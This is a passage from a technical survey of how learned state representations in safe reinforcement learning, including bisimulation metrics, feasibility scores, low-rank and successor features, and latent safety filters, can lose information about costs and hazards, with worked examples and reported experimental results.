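A robot's camera can produce too many images to tabulate the distances between them, so an engineer can train an encoder in which the distance between two latents approximates the bisimulation distance between their states. Most researchers want this encoder to discard distractions, such as clouds moving behind a road. By the same standard, the person in W is a distraction, because their presence doesn't change the reward. The encoder is therefore trained to keep information about a hazard only if the hazard affects the reward or the designer adds a cost to the training target. In the versions that people usually train, even an added cost can stop making the encoder keep that information once the policy has become careful.

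### How Deep Bisimulation for Control trains an encoder

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced the best-known method, Deep Bisimulation for Control, or DBC. The agent stores each state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, a record of past experience. Training then repeats these steps:

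1. Draw a batch of experiences from the buffer and shuffle a copy of it, which gives random pairs i and j.
2. Encode the two states of each pair as latents z_i and z_j.
3. Use a learned dynamics model to predict a Gaussian distribution over the next latent, given each latent and the action the agent took there.
4. Adjust the encoder to reduce the loss

J = ( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ · W₂(P̂(·|z_i,a_i), P̂(·|z_j,a_j)) )²

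Here ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ sums the absolute differences between the two latents' coordinates, and W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for Gaussians. The last two terms give the target for the distance between the latents. Suppose two latents are 3 apart, their rewards differ by 0.5 and their predicted next latents are 2 apart. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.5 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.48, which is less than 3, so the update moves the latents closer together. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, trains the policy, and the critic's error also adjusts the encoder.

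Suppose a pair consists of an image of K and an image of W, and the robot drove fast in both. Both rewards are 1 and both runs end, so the target is 0 and the update pushes the latents together. The critic's error doesn't push them apart, because "fast" has the same reward value in both corridors.

If the robot drives fast in one corridor and slowly in the other, the target is 0.2. If it chooses each speed half of the time, the average target is 0.1. Two different images of K also have an average target of 0.1, so the loss does not separate K from W any more than it separates two images of the same clear corridor.

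Zhang and colleagues prove that a latent that matches the metric contains information about every causal ancestor of the reward, meaning every variable that affects it directly or through other variables. They conclude that the encoder will also work for a new reward function that depends on a subset of these variables. An encoder trained for walking should work for running but not for picking up objects, since the objects don't influence walking. A cost is a new reward function, and the person in W is not a causal ancestor of the original reward.

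An encoder trained with a bisimulation metric can lose information that a cost depends on, even if the cost depends only on causal ancestors of the reward. Suppose a machine can have two permanent faults, A and B, and its reward drops by 1 if at least one is present. Both faults are then causal ancestors of the reward. But a machine with only fault A earns the same rewards forever as a machine with only fault B, so the bisimulation distance between them is 0. The encoder may therefore fail to distinguish them, even if fault A leaks gas and fault B doesn't.

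### Distractors and traffic

Zhang and colleagues first tested DBC on nine simulated robot-control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with images as input. They used plain backgrounds, backgrounds with drifting coloured circles, and natural videos. With plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs the image generally did best. DBC's returns held steady with the circles, and with the videos it did substantially better than the alternatives. An encoder trained with circles also worked with videos. New policies learned to stand and run using another encoder that had been trained on walking and then frozen. None of these tasks had a cost, and discarding the background was always right.

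Their driving task is closer to a safety problem. In the CARLA simulator, a car drives along a highway with 20 other vehicles for 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds, and the encoder receives a 300-degree view from five cameras. The reward at each step is

r = progress in metres − 0.0001 · impulse − |steer|

where the impulse measures how hard the car hits something, in newton-seconds. So the reward does contain a collision penalty, and the experiment can't show whether DBC keeps hazards that the reward leaves out.

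These are averages over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps. The DeepMDP baseline trains its encoder to predict the reward and its own next latent. The last column is crash intensity divided by distance.

| Method | Successes (100 m) | Distance (m) | Crash intensity | Crash intensity per metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 12% | 123.2 | 4,604 | 37.4 |
| DeepMDP | 17% | 106.7 | 1,958 | 18.4 |
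| DBC | 24% | 179.0 | 2,673 | 14.9 |

The DBC agent drove farthest and had the lowest crash intensity per metre. But a CMDP budget usually applies to a whole run, and with a limit of 2,000 on total crash intensity, the DeepMDP agent would meet the constraint and the DBC agent would not.

If crash intensity is the total impulse per episode, the crash penalty lowers DBC's return by only 0.27, the same as losing 27 centimetres of progress. But a crash can also stop the car from making progress. Zhang and colleagues show that the encoder places images of the overturned car close together, and describe these states as equally stuck and low in value. The latent may well keep information about obstacles more because of this lost progress than because of the penalty.

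Their encoder also discards information about the type of obstacle. Zhang and colleagues point out that a dark wall, a bright car and a truck on the right-hand side are equivalent for this task. Enforcing a constraint that treats a wall differently from a cyclist would require that information.

### Collapse when rewards hardly differ

DBC's metric is on-policy, which means that it compares what happens in two states under the current policy. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, prove that under such a metric no two states can be farther apart than

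c_R/(1 − c_T) · (largest difference in expected reward between any two states)

where c_R is the weight on the reward term and c_T the weight on the next-state term. In DBC's loss they are 1 and γ. If the agent earns the same reward everywhere, as often happens early in a task with sparse rewards, this limit is 0. The encoder can then meet its target by mapping every input to a single point, which is called representation collapse. The policy needs the latents to find better rewards, so collapse can also prevent the policy from ever finding the rewards that would end it.

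Replacing the reward with a cost would make this worse, because harm is rare in any system that works reasonably well. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also prove that, with deterministic transitions, the average distance between states is c_R/(1 − c_T) times the average difference in reward. Suppose a patrolling robot incurs a cost of 1 on one step in a thousand. The average difference in cost between two randomly chosen steps is then about 0.002. With c_R = 1 and c_T = γ = 0.99, the average cost distance is about 0.2 out of a possible 100.

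Embeddings can also fail in the opposite way, called an embedding explosion. DBC's target is computed partly from predicted latents. If the dynamics model predicts latents that are too far apart, the target grows and the encoder spreads its latents further, which may push the next predictions even farther apart. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong observed this in a balancing task with sparse rewards.

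They propose three remedies:

- A limit on the size of each latent keeps distances within the range the theory allows. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, each latent must lie within 50 of the origin. A cost term of the same size would double this radius.
- An intrinsic reward gives the agent a bonus when the dynamics model predicts badly, so rewards vary even before the agent succeeds at the task.
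- An inverse dynamics loss trains the encoder so that a second network can work out the agent's action from two successive latents.

In a version of the balancing task, the agent earned a reward only within 1% of the usual range of angles. SAC solved it without distractors but failed once the researchers added enough random numbers to the input. DBC struggled with and without distractors, while the method with a size limit and intrinsic rewards succeeded. In a sparse-reward task in which a car must climb a hill, every method without intrinsic rewards stayed near zero, and DBC with intrinsic rewards was unstable until the researchers added the size limit. Inverse dynamics made learning faster and more stable.

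The remedies prevent the encoder from losing everything, but they don't separate K from W. The size limit only stops latents from spreading too far. Inverse dynamics keeps information that helps identify the robot's action, but the robot's own movement can reveal the action without any information about the person. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong argue that the inverse dynamics loss leaves out whatever the agent can't influence, which helps with a video background but not with a bystander. The intrinsic reward encourages the robot to enter unfamiliar situations, some of which may be dangerous. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also warn that removing information unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in new situations.

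### The on-policy blind spot

An on-policy metric also merges two states, at distance 0, if they differ only in the effect of an action that the current policy never takes. This can happen even when rewards vary widely elsewhere.

The obvious repair is to add a cost difference to the target. In the corridors, both actions end the run, so the distance between K and W is just the difference in expected reward plus the difference in expected cost. If the robot drives fast with probability x in K and y in W, this distance is

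0.2 · |x − y| + y

| Policy | Reward difference | Cost difference | Distance between K and W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast in K, fast one time in five in W | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Fast in K, slow in W | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Always slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a policy that always drives slowly, the distance between K and W is still 0, although the target now includes the cost. The policy that drives fast only in K separates them, but the robot can follow it only if its latents already differ between the two corridors.

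The budget determines whether training can separate K and W once they are merged. While they share a latent, x and y are equal and the distance is y. With a budget of 0.1, the robot can drive fast one time in five, so the distance is 0.2 and training can still separate the latents. With a budget of 0, the robot has to drive slowly everywhere, so the distance is 0 and the corridors stay merged. The robot then earns 0.8, when it could have earned 0.9 by driving fast in K.

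This is an instance of a general limit. If a policy's expected cost is 0 in every state, the bound from the last subsection, applied to costs instead of rewards, implies that the cost distance between any two states is 0, so the policy's encoder has no cost signal to learn from.

A robot whose encoder merges K and W harms nobody as long as it drives slowly. It can become dangerous when someone freezes the encoder and reuses it for another task, as Zhang and colleagues did with their walking encoder. If the new task has a deadline that requires faster driving, the new policy can't speed up in K without also speeding up in W.

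In practice, old data reduce the problem for a while. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared DBC with four later methods and found that all five aim at on-policy distances but take their rewards from a replay buffer, which contains the actions of earlier policies. They list this as a gap between theory and practice, but it helps with costs. If the robot drove fast in 1% of the buffer's visits to W, the average cost difference between K and W is 0.01 instead of 0. This signal is weak and disappears when newer data replace the old.

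#### Comparing states across all actions

The original bisimulation metric takes the maximum over actions, so it doesn't have this blind spot. When the metric includes a cost term, K and W are 1 apart whatever the robot does, and the doors in front of them are γ apart.

An on-policy cost distance limits the difference in cost value only under the current policy, so the guarantee no longer applies when the policy changes. An all-action distance of 0 in both reward and cost guarantees much more, because it is equivalent to reward-and-cost bisimulation.

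*MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) explains that when two states are a positive distance apart, the all-action metric limits the difference between their optimal values but not between their values under an arbitrary policy. Applied to costs, it limits the difference between the lowest achievable costs. Suppose two corridors each contain a person, with slightly different costs for driving fast. The distance between them is small, but a policy that drives fast in one and slowly in the other has very different costs in the two corridors. A neural network could learn such a policy even if the latents are close together, as long as they aren't identical.

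The all-action metric is also harder to compute. Castro and colleagues estimate that the exact calculation takes on the order of n⁵ operations per action for n states, or 10¹⁵ for a problem with only 1,000 states. If actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the maximum over actions usually can't be computed exactly. The robot also needs to know the cost of driving fast in W, which it never observes if it always drives slowly. Someone has to write the cost as a formula that works for untried actions, or collect examples in a simulator or under supervision.

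### From MICo to the metrics of 2025 and 2026

Castro and colleagues proposed the MICo distance to reduce the computation. It follows one policy and replaces the Wasserstein distance with the average distance between next states drawn independently from the two states. This takes on the order of n⁴ operations. The distance is also an ordinary value function for a larger problem, in which each state is a pair of the original states and the reward is the difference between their rewards. An agent can therefore learn it from samples. In their experiments, adding MICo improved a range of agents on Atari games, and both SAC and DBC on the DeepMind Control Suite.

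A cost version would learn from cost differences in the same way, and its distances would bound differences in cost value under the current policy. But if the robot always drives slowly, the MICo distance between K and W is still 0.

#### A distance between state-action pairs

*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies another flaw in on-policy distances. These distances compare average rewards, so two states can look identical even if different actions earn the reward in each. With costs, the same flaw could merge W with Z, the corridor where driving slowly blocks a fire exit. A robot that chooses each speed half of the time has an average reward of 0.9 and an average cost of 0.5 in both corridors. The on-policy distance between them is 0 even with a cost term, although the safe speed in one is the harmful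 speed in the other.

Their revised metric has two parts. The distance G compares state-action pairs, and the distance U averages G over the actions that the policy chooses in each state:

G((s₁,a₁),(s₂,a₂)) = |R(s₁,a₁) − R(s₂,a₂)| + γ · (average of U over the next states)

If we add the cost difference, G between "fast" in W and "fast" in Z is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, while G between "fast" in W and "fast" in a corridor identical to W is 0. An encoder has to separate W from Z to match both values. U alone wouldn't be enough, because it is 0.6 in both comparisons.

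G also covers actions that the policy doesn't take. Under a policy that always drives slowly, G between "fast" in K and "fast" in W is 1. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that G limits the difference between Q-values, so a cost version would limit the difference in cost after trying one action and then returning to the current policy. However, G doesn't distinguish entering one door from entering the other. The doors lead to K and W, and U between those rooms is 0 because the policy drives slowly, so G is also 0. The training loss also uses only actions from the replay buffer, so the robot still needs some way to learn the cost of driving fast in W.

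Zhang, Wang and colleagues built the new distance into MICo and into SimSR, a related method that measures the angle between latents. They tested both on nine image-based tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The original versions often did worse than DrQ-v2, the algorithm they were meant to improve. The revised MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight tasks and the revised SimSR on all nine. On the hard version of a reaching task, the return rose from 307 to 963 for MICo and from 95 to 857 for SimSR. These results are averages over three training runs and measure only reward.

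The revised methods also learn the weight c on the next-state term, instead of fixing it at γ. This could weaken a cost guarantee. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show that if the weight is below γ, the usual limit on the difference in value needs an extra term. For signals between 0 and 1, this term is

2(γ − c)/((1 − γ)(1 − c))

With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.9, the bound on the difference between two values is 180, although they can't differ by more than 100. Returns in experiments were still surprisingly good with weights below γ, so a setting that helps performance may give a designer no useful guarantee.

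#### Predicted rewards

In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) address collapse under sparse rewards. Their method, TEB, trains a network to predict a Gaussian distribution of rewards and compares samples from these predictions instead of the observed rewards. The predicted spread can't fall below a fixed minimum, so samples differ even in regions where every true reward is 0. Liang and colleagues prove that the expected largest distance within such a region then stays above 0. The agent also gets an exploration bonus based on the metric.

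On six robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards, TEB did better than all the baselines. Its best success rate was 87.9% at pulling an object with a stick and 98.4% at pushing one back. In a maze without rewards, it covered 87% of the map, compared with 71% for the best previous method. The maze experiment used TEB's exploration bonus but didn't train an encoder.

The added randomness keeps latents apart without encoding what makes a state dangerous. If the predicted rewards in K and W have the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, two samples differ by 0.11 on average, and so do samples from two clear corridors. Predicting costs in the same way wouldn't fix this, because TEB's metric would still average over the current policy's actions.

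### Does the metric produce the gains?

DBC and several of its successors combine the metric with other training losses, so good returns don't show that the metric is responsible. Luo and colleagues tested whether it is by comparing the five metric methods with SAC and DeepMDP, neither of which uses a metric loss. They used 20 tasks with numerical inputs and 14 with images, in 370 combinations of task and noise.

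DBC was consistently the worst of the seven methods. SimSR did best in most numerical tasks and RAP in most image tasks, but SAC and DeepMDP were strong competitors. SimSR's success depended heavily on self-prediction, the next-latent loss that DeepMDP also uses. Layer normalisation, which rescales the encoder's output, also made a large difference. On a hard task in which a robot finger turns an object, it raised DeepMDP's return from 168 to 926 out of 1,000. With the same technique, SimSR scored 917 and DBC about 96.

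These results conflict with the original DBC experiments, in which DBC beat DeepMDP on tasks with video backgrounds and on driving in traffic. Luo and colleagues tested far more tasks and noise settings, and found that grey natural videos, a common test in earlier work, were hardly more difficult than a plain background for SAC and DeepMDP. Their comparison is the stronger evidence on distractors, although it doesn't include driving.

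They also trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, using data that a SAC agent collected. To measure how well it ignored noise, they defined a denoising factor:

(N − P)/(N + P)

P is the average distance between latents of observations that differ only in noise, and N is the average distance between latents of randomly chosen observations. A perfect encoder scores 1. The metric loss alone removed some noise, but self-prediction removed more. Adding the metric loss to self-prediction generally didn't help.

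A high score is no evidence that an encoder keeps information about hazards. Luo and colleagues define noise as anything that changes independently of the agent and the task and doesn't affect the reward. A bystander whom the robot can't influence fits this definition, so an encoder that scores 1 must give K and W the same latent.

Self-prediction and reward prediction together define model-irrelevance, so they don't separate K from W either. But they are easier to fix than an on-policy metric. DeepMDP's reward predictor takes the action as an input, and a cost predictor could do the same. It would have to predict a cost of 0 for "fast" in K and 1 for "fast" in W, even if the current policy always drives slowly. Training it would still require data with enough fast driving in W.

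## Do representations trained on a cost signal preserve it?

Several methods train an encoder on costs as well as rewards. In most of the published comparisons, an agent with such an encoder earns more reward than one that uses the same algorithm without it, at a similar or lower cost. But these comparisons don't show that states with the same latent have the same costs, and few of the methods have a theorem about constraints. The most detailed theorem is about features that predict transitions, and those features can leave out the immediate cost.

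### Predicting the cost at each step

The most direct approach is a latent world model, a network that predicts the next latent state and the reward from the current latent state and action. The agent can practise on its predictions instead of in the real environment. Safe SLAC and SafeDreamer are world models that also predict the cost. Mani and colleagues describe SafeDreamer as adding Lagrangian methods to a world model.

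If all these predictions were exact for every action, states with the same latent would have the same reward, the same cost and the same probabilities of moving to each latent. The encoder would then satisfy reward-and-cost bisimulation and preserve the constrained optimum for every budget. When the predictions are inexact, the *WAE-PCN* bound limits the average error in the cost value.

That bound can hold even if the latent contains no information about the cost. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each violation and commits one every thousand steps on average. A predictor that always outputs 0 misses every violation, but its average error is 0.001. At γ = 0.99, the bound then allows an error of 0.1 in the cost value, which is as large as the average cost value.

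### A smoother target for rare costs

Cen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this problem. They point out that rare costs make the cost value change abruptly, which makes it hard to learn. Their method, FCSRL, trains the encoder to predict a feasibility score instead:

F(s,a) = E[ max_t γ^t · C(s_t,a_t) ]

Each cost is 0 or 1, so the largest discounted cost in a run depends only on when the first violation happens. F is therefore the discounted probability of harm, which equals the cost value in a problem where only the first violation has a cost. Cen and colleagues prove that as γ approaches 1, 1 − F approaches the probability that the agent never violates the constraint.

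They also prove that, along any single run, the score changes less per step on average than the discounted sum of costs does. For example, if a run has ten consecutive violations and no others, and γ = 0.99, the sum of costs is 9.56 at the first violation and falls to 0 over the next ten steps. The score stays at 1 until the last violation has passed and then drops to 0.

FCSRL trains the encoder with two losses. For the first, a transition model predicts the next few latents from the current latent and the actions. For the second, another network predicts the feasibility score from the latent alone. The target for this score is the larger of the current cost and γ times the predicted score of the next latent.

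We can work out what perfect training would preserve, although neither of these two propositions concerns which states the encoder merges. If the cost depends only on the state, the score is 1 in unsafe states and at most γ everywhere else, so it determines the immediate cost. If the latent also determines the probabilities of the next latent for every action, the encoder satisfies cost-model irrelevance. It then preserves the full cost value, even though the score does not count repeated violations.

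This argument fails when the cost depends on the action. Like the on-policy distances, the score averages over the policy's actions. The encoder may therefore merge W with Z if the robot chooses each speed half the time, and K with W if the robot always drives slowly. Random transitions also cause a problem, because the transition model predicts a single next latent instead of a distribution.

#### What each part contributes

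Cen and colleagues tested FCSRL on simulated robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, six with numerical inputs and three with images. The table shows how removing parts of the method affected results on two of the numerical tasks. They used TD3-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to an ordinary actor-critic method, as the base algorithm and set the cost limit to 10.

| Version | PointGoal2: reward | PointGoal2: cost | PointButton1: reward | PointButton1: cost |
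|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FCSRL | 12.7 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 9.8 |
| Without the next-latent loss | 10.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| Without the feasibility loss | 7.1 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Policy sees only the latent | 5.9 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 9.6 |

The costs are all close to 10 because the multiplier adjusts until the average cost is near the limit, so they show little about the encoder. The rewards are more informative, since an agent that estimates costs well can get more reward within the same cost limit.

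In the first three versions, the policy receives the raw state along with the latent, so it still has any information the encoder drops. Only the last version uses the latent as an abstraction, giving the policy no raw state. Its reward is 54% lower than full FCSRL's on PointGoal2 and 32% lower on PointButton1. Cen and colleagues suggest that the latent captures safety but misses features that matter for the reward. If so, this policy would have the same weakness as the abstract policy in *AlwaysSafe*.

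On the image tasks, the policy sees only the latent. SPR, an encoder trained to predict future latents without a cost signal, exceeded the cost limit on two of the three tasks. FCSRL did well on both reward and cost, as did a version of it that predicts the ordinary cost value. These results are better evidence that the cost signal helps when the encoder has to replace the raw observation.

Cen and colleagues also varied the cost limit on two of the numerical tasks. FCSRL performed about as well as the cost-value version when the limit was above 30, but its advantage grew as the limit became stricter.

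### Predicting how soon harm will come

Mani and colleagues train a network to predict how many steps remain before the next unsafe state. Their steps-to-cost model outputs a probability for each range of step counts up to a fixed horizon, including the probability of reaching the horizon safely. After each episode, they label every state with the number of steps that passed before the next unsafe state. The agent receives the predicted probabilities along with its usual state or encoded image.

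They added the model to four constrained algorithms. The table gives results with and without the model on PointGoal1, a navigation task, and on a task in which a robot hand turns a pen. The costs and drops cover all of training.

| Algorithm | PointGoal1: return | PointGoal1: cost per 100 steps | Pen: return | Pen: number of drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6.25 → 11.63 | 1.61 → 1.49 | 4,154 → 7,176 | 6,667 → 4,797 |
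| TRPO-PID | 2.96 → 7.31 | 1.09 → 1.07 | 4,809 → 5,963 | 6,629 → 5,311 |
| SauteRL | 3.63 → 4.46 | 1.08 → 1.05 | 3,831 → 4,094 | 9,100 → 6,316 |
| CRPO | 7.49 → 10.49 | 1.58 → 1.51 | 7,893 → 8,800 | 5,752 → 4,626 |

Average performance and average cost improved for every algorithm on these tasks and on two others, a driving task and PointButton1. But the results varied widely across the five training runs, and cost fell by only 2% to 7% on the two navigation tasks. The gain in return was larger when the agent learned from camera images. CPO's return on PointGoal1 rose from 2.54 to 8.13, and its cost per 100 steps fell from 2.0 to 1.7.

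The steps-to-cost model doesn't merge any states, because it only adds information. Its output alone would not preserve the cost value. One violation three steps from now gets the same label as ten violations that begin three steps from now, although the ten violations could use up a budget of 10. The output also doesn't identify which action causes the harm.

The model can also miss hazards beyond its horizon. Mani and colleagues give the example of an agent at the start of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. The agent is already in serious danger, but the model rates its state as safe because the harm is many steps away.

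The comparison of training data supports the earlier concern about on-policy signals. Predicting the probability of harm under the current policy didn't help CPO, whose cost critic already contains this information. Predicting the distribution of distances helped when the training data came from the current policy's runs, and helped more when it also included runs of earlier policies.

The learned model can also help in a new task. Mani and colleagues trained it on PointButton1, froze it and used it on PointGoal1. CPO learned faster with the frozen model than without any model, but a model trained on PointGoal1 itself gave better final performance. The two tasks place their hazards differently, so a frozen model may not detect them in the new task.

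### A cost term in a bisimulation metric

The methods above predict costs without using a distance between states. *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Ding et al., 2023) adds a cost to the metric used by Deep Bisimulation for Control. Its system, FUSION, learns to drive from recorded data. FUSION's exact relation merges two states only if they have the same reward, the same cost and the same next-state probabilities for every action. This is slightly stricter than reward-and-cost bisimulation, which compares only the probabilities of moving to each block of merged states.

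The encoder learns to match an approximate version of this relation, the distance

d(s₁,s₂) = E[ |R(s₁,a₁) − R(s₂,a₂)| + λ · |C(s₁,a₁) − C(s₂,a₂)| + γ · W₂(P̂(·|s₁,a₁), P̂(·|s₂,a₂)) ]

where a₁ and a₂ are the policy's actions in the two states. Reward and cost have separate absolute values, so their differences can't cancel as they can in R − λC. At λ = 0.2, "fast" in W and "fast" in Y differ by 0.2 in the reward term and by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 in the cost term, for a total of 0.4.

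Lin and colleagues also reduce the on-policy blind spot by training on 2,000 recorded trajectories from simulated drivers with different levels of aggressiveness. These data include risky driving, so the cost signal doesn't disappear when the learned policy becomes careful.

Lin and colleagues don't prove that the metric preserves a constraint. If the metric is exact, the earlier induction for d_C still works and gives

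|V_C(s₁) − V_C(s₂)| ≤ d(s₁,s₂)/λ

In FUSION the actions come from the recorded drivers, so this bound wouldn't cover the new policy the system learns. The trained encoder also matches the distances only approximately, and the loss averages the errors over pairs of states.

The experiments do show a large benefit from the bisimulation loss. Lin and colleagues tested FUSION in the MetaDrive simulator with a cost limit of 1, both in ordinary traffic and in traffic 1.5 times as dense as in training.

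| Traffic | Version | Reward | Cost | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Without the bisimulation loss | 104.5 | 3.46 | 58% |
| Ordinary | Full FUSION | 140.0 | 0.52 | 90% |
| Denser | Without the bisimulation loss | 90.3 | 5.60 | 8% |
| Denser | Full FUSION | 117.4 | 0.90 | 82% |

This comparison removes the whole bisimulation loss, including its reward and transition terms, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the cost term. Comparing against a version with the original reward-only metric would isolate the cost term's effect.

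Much of the reduction in cost also comes from less speeding. Colliding or leaving the road each adds 1 to the cost and ends the run. Without the bisimulation loss, only 42% of runs in ordinary traffic failed, so these events account for at most 0.84 of the average cost of 3.46, even if every failed run involved both. The rest must come from speeding, which depends on the car's own speed and is probably much easier to encode than a hazard on the road.

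### Features that serve every cost

FCSRL, the steps-to-cost model and FUSION each train on one particular cost. In a low-rank MDP, the same features can be used for the future part of any cost. *Low-rank* means that the transition probabilities factor as

P(s′|s,a) = ψ(s,a) · μ(s′)

where ψ(s,a) and μ(s′) are vectors of d numbers and the dot is their inner product. In a simple case, there are d basic distributions over next states, and ψ(s,a) gives the proportions in which an action mixes them. A problem with a million states might need only ten such numbers for each state and action.

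Substituting this product into the equation for the cost Q-value under any policy gives

Q_C(s,a) = C(s,a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · V_C(s′) = C(s,a) + γ · ψ(s,a) · w

where w = Σ_s′ μ(s′) · V_C(s′). The vector w depends on the policy and the cost, but not on the current state or action. The future part of the cost is therefore linear in ψ for every policy and every cost function. If the designer changes the cost, w changes but ψ doesn't.

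The immediate cost C(s,a) is not part of this product, so ψ may contain no information about it. In the corridors, "fast" has the same next state in K and W, so ψ can be the same for both. In that case, no function of ψ can output a cost of 0 in K and 1 in W. The doors in front of the corridors lead to different states, so their features must differ, and low-rank features therefore preserve the information that a door leads to danger even when they lose the cost inside the corridor. The designer can preserve that cost by adding C(s,a) as another feature.

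#### Learning the features under a constraint

*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* gives an algorithm that learns ψ and μ from data. Its constraint requires the expected total utility to be at least b. A cost limit can be written in this form by changing the sign and scale.

In each round, the algorithm starts from a state that its previous policy would visit and takes three actions in a row, partly at random. It uses maximum likelihood to fit ψ and μ to all the transitions collected so far. It then plans with a Lagrangian objective, adding a bonus to both reward and utility where the data are sparse. Finally, it updates the multiplier.

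If the trial actions are uniformly random, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the total shortfall in utility over K rounds is at most of order

|A| · B · d² · √K/(1−γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, B is the cap on the bonus, and the expression omits logarithmic factors. The bound on total lost return has the same form, divided by a safety margin θ. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The number of states doesn't appear, so the theorem also covers continuous state spaces.

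The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The transitions are exactly low-rank, and the learner has a finite set of candidate models that includes the true one.
- Some policy exceeds the required utility by at least θ, where θ is positive.
- The algorithm always finds the best-fitting candidate and the best plan exactly.
- The learner can sample states from a policy's discounted distribution of visits, for example by restarting and running the policy for a random number of steps.

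The second assumption rules out a budget of 0 when costs are never negative. The theorem is about the policies the algorithm returns, so it doesn't show that states and actions with equal learned features have equal costs.

The constants in the bound are also large. With ten features, four actions, γ = 0.99 and B set to 1, the bound is 4 million × √K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Totals lie between 0 and 1 in this problem, so the average shortfall cannot exceed 1. The bound gives a tighter limit than that only after about 16 trillion rounds.

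#### Which violations count

This theorem lets a surplus in one round offset a shortfall in another. If the utility alternates between 0.1 above the limit and 0.1 below it, the net shortfall is 0, although half the policies break the constraint. A second algorithm adds up only the shortfalls. It searches until it finds a policy whose pessimistic utility estimate meets the limit, but if no candidate does, it uses the last one.

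When the second algorithm explores with random actions, its total violation also grows like √K, up to other factors, while its lost return can grow like K^(3/4). The proof also assumes that the best action in each state is better than the others by a fixed margin. The paper states that neither algorithm guarantees safety in every episode during learning.

The √K bounds also exclude harm from the trial actions. A robot that chooses its speed uniformly at random drives fast past the person in half of its trials in W. The paper gives separate bounds for a policy that takes random actions less often over time. With the best schedules, lost return and violations grow like K^(3/4) for the first algorithm and K^(7/8) for the second.

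#### The neural version

The paper also tests a neural version on Safety Gym. This version replaces the maximum-likelihood step with a loss that a network can minimise on small batches. The baseline applies the same Lagrangian method to raw states and actions. The paper reports averages over three runs of a million steps, with the standard deviation for cost.

| Task | Return, raw input | Return, learned features | Cost, raw input | Cost, learned features |
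|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | −1.38 | −0.14 | 27.9 ± 19.0 | 16.5 ± 12.7 |
| PointPush1 | −1.40 | −0.17 | 32.2 ± 14.7 | 12.1 ± 7.0 |
| PointPush2 | −1.40 | −0.03 | 13.0 ± 8.2 | 10.9 ± 3.9 |

The learned features improved both averages on all three tasks, but every return is below 0. Plain CPO reached a return of 6.25 on PointGoal1 in Mani and colleagues' experiments, although the training set-ups differ. The agents with learned features may have had lower costs without learning to do the tasks. The table may also leave out tasks on which the features didn't help, because the appendix describes it as "completed positive results".

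The derivation shows that the neural version can lose cost information. Its cost critics receive only the learned features, which the algorithm trains on a separate representation loss. If that loss measures only how well the features predict transitions, "fast" in K and "fast" in W can have the same features, and the critics then can't assign them different costs. This is less likely to matter in Safety Gym, where many costs depend on the robot's position, which also affects where it can go next.

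#### Successor features

Another method gets a linear cost value without assuming low-rank transitions. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, train features ψ from which a linear function can predict the immediate cost, so that C(s,a) = w_C · ψ(s,a). A second network learns the successor features M, the discounted total of ψ that the agent can expect under its policy:

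M(s,a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · ψ(s_t,a_t) ]
Q_C(s,a) = w_C · M(s,a)

The second equation follows because w_C is the same at every step, so we can take it outside the sum. Low-rank features make the future cost linear for every policy but can omit the immediate cost. Successor features include the immediate cost, but M is correct for only one policy. The training loss also includes a term for reconstructing the state and action from the features, so if training succeeded exactly, the features wouldn't merge anything.

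Girstl and colleagues tested their method, SafeDSR, on a two-dimensional grid with one, two or three rooms and a cost budget of 5. They compared it with SafeDQN, which explores in the same way but learns a single Q-function for R − λC. SafeDQN reached the goal within budget more often in one room, while SafeDSR did so more often in two and three rooms. With more training, SafeDQN could reach a much higher success rate in two rooms, so part of SafeDSR's advantage there came from learning faster.

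They then moved the costly area and refitted only the reward and cost weights. The agent quickly changed its route, even in a test where most of the safe area became costly and the costly area became safe. Encoders that had also trained on random observations from the whole grid generally did better. Without these observations, training the full model further sometimes made the results worse. Girstl and colleagues suspect that the encoder lacked good features for places the agent had learned to avoid.

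## How much safety information do trained encoders lose in practice?

Returns and costs show how well an agent does with an encoder, but not what its latent contains. Research on latent safety filters tests this more directly. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced these filters for hazards that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to write as a formula, such as sweets spilling from an open bag. Their filter works inside a latent world model. A classifier ℓ(z) is negative if the latent z represents a failure, and a value function looks ahead:

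V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)] }

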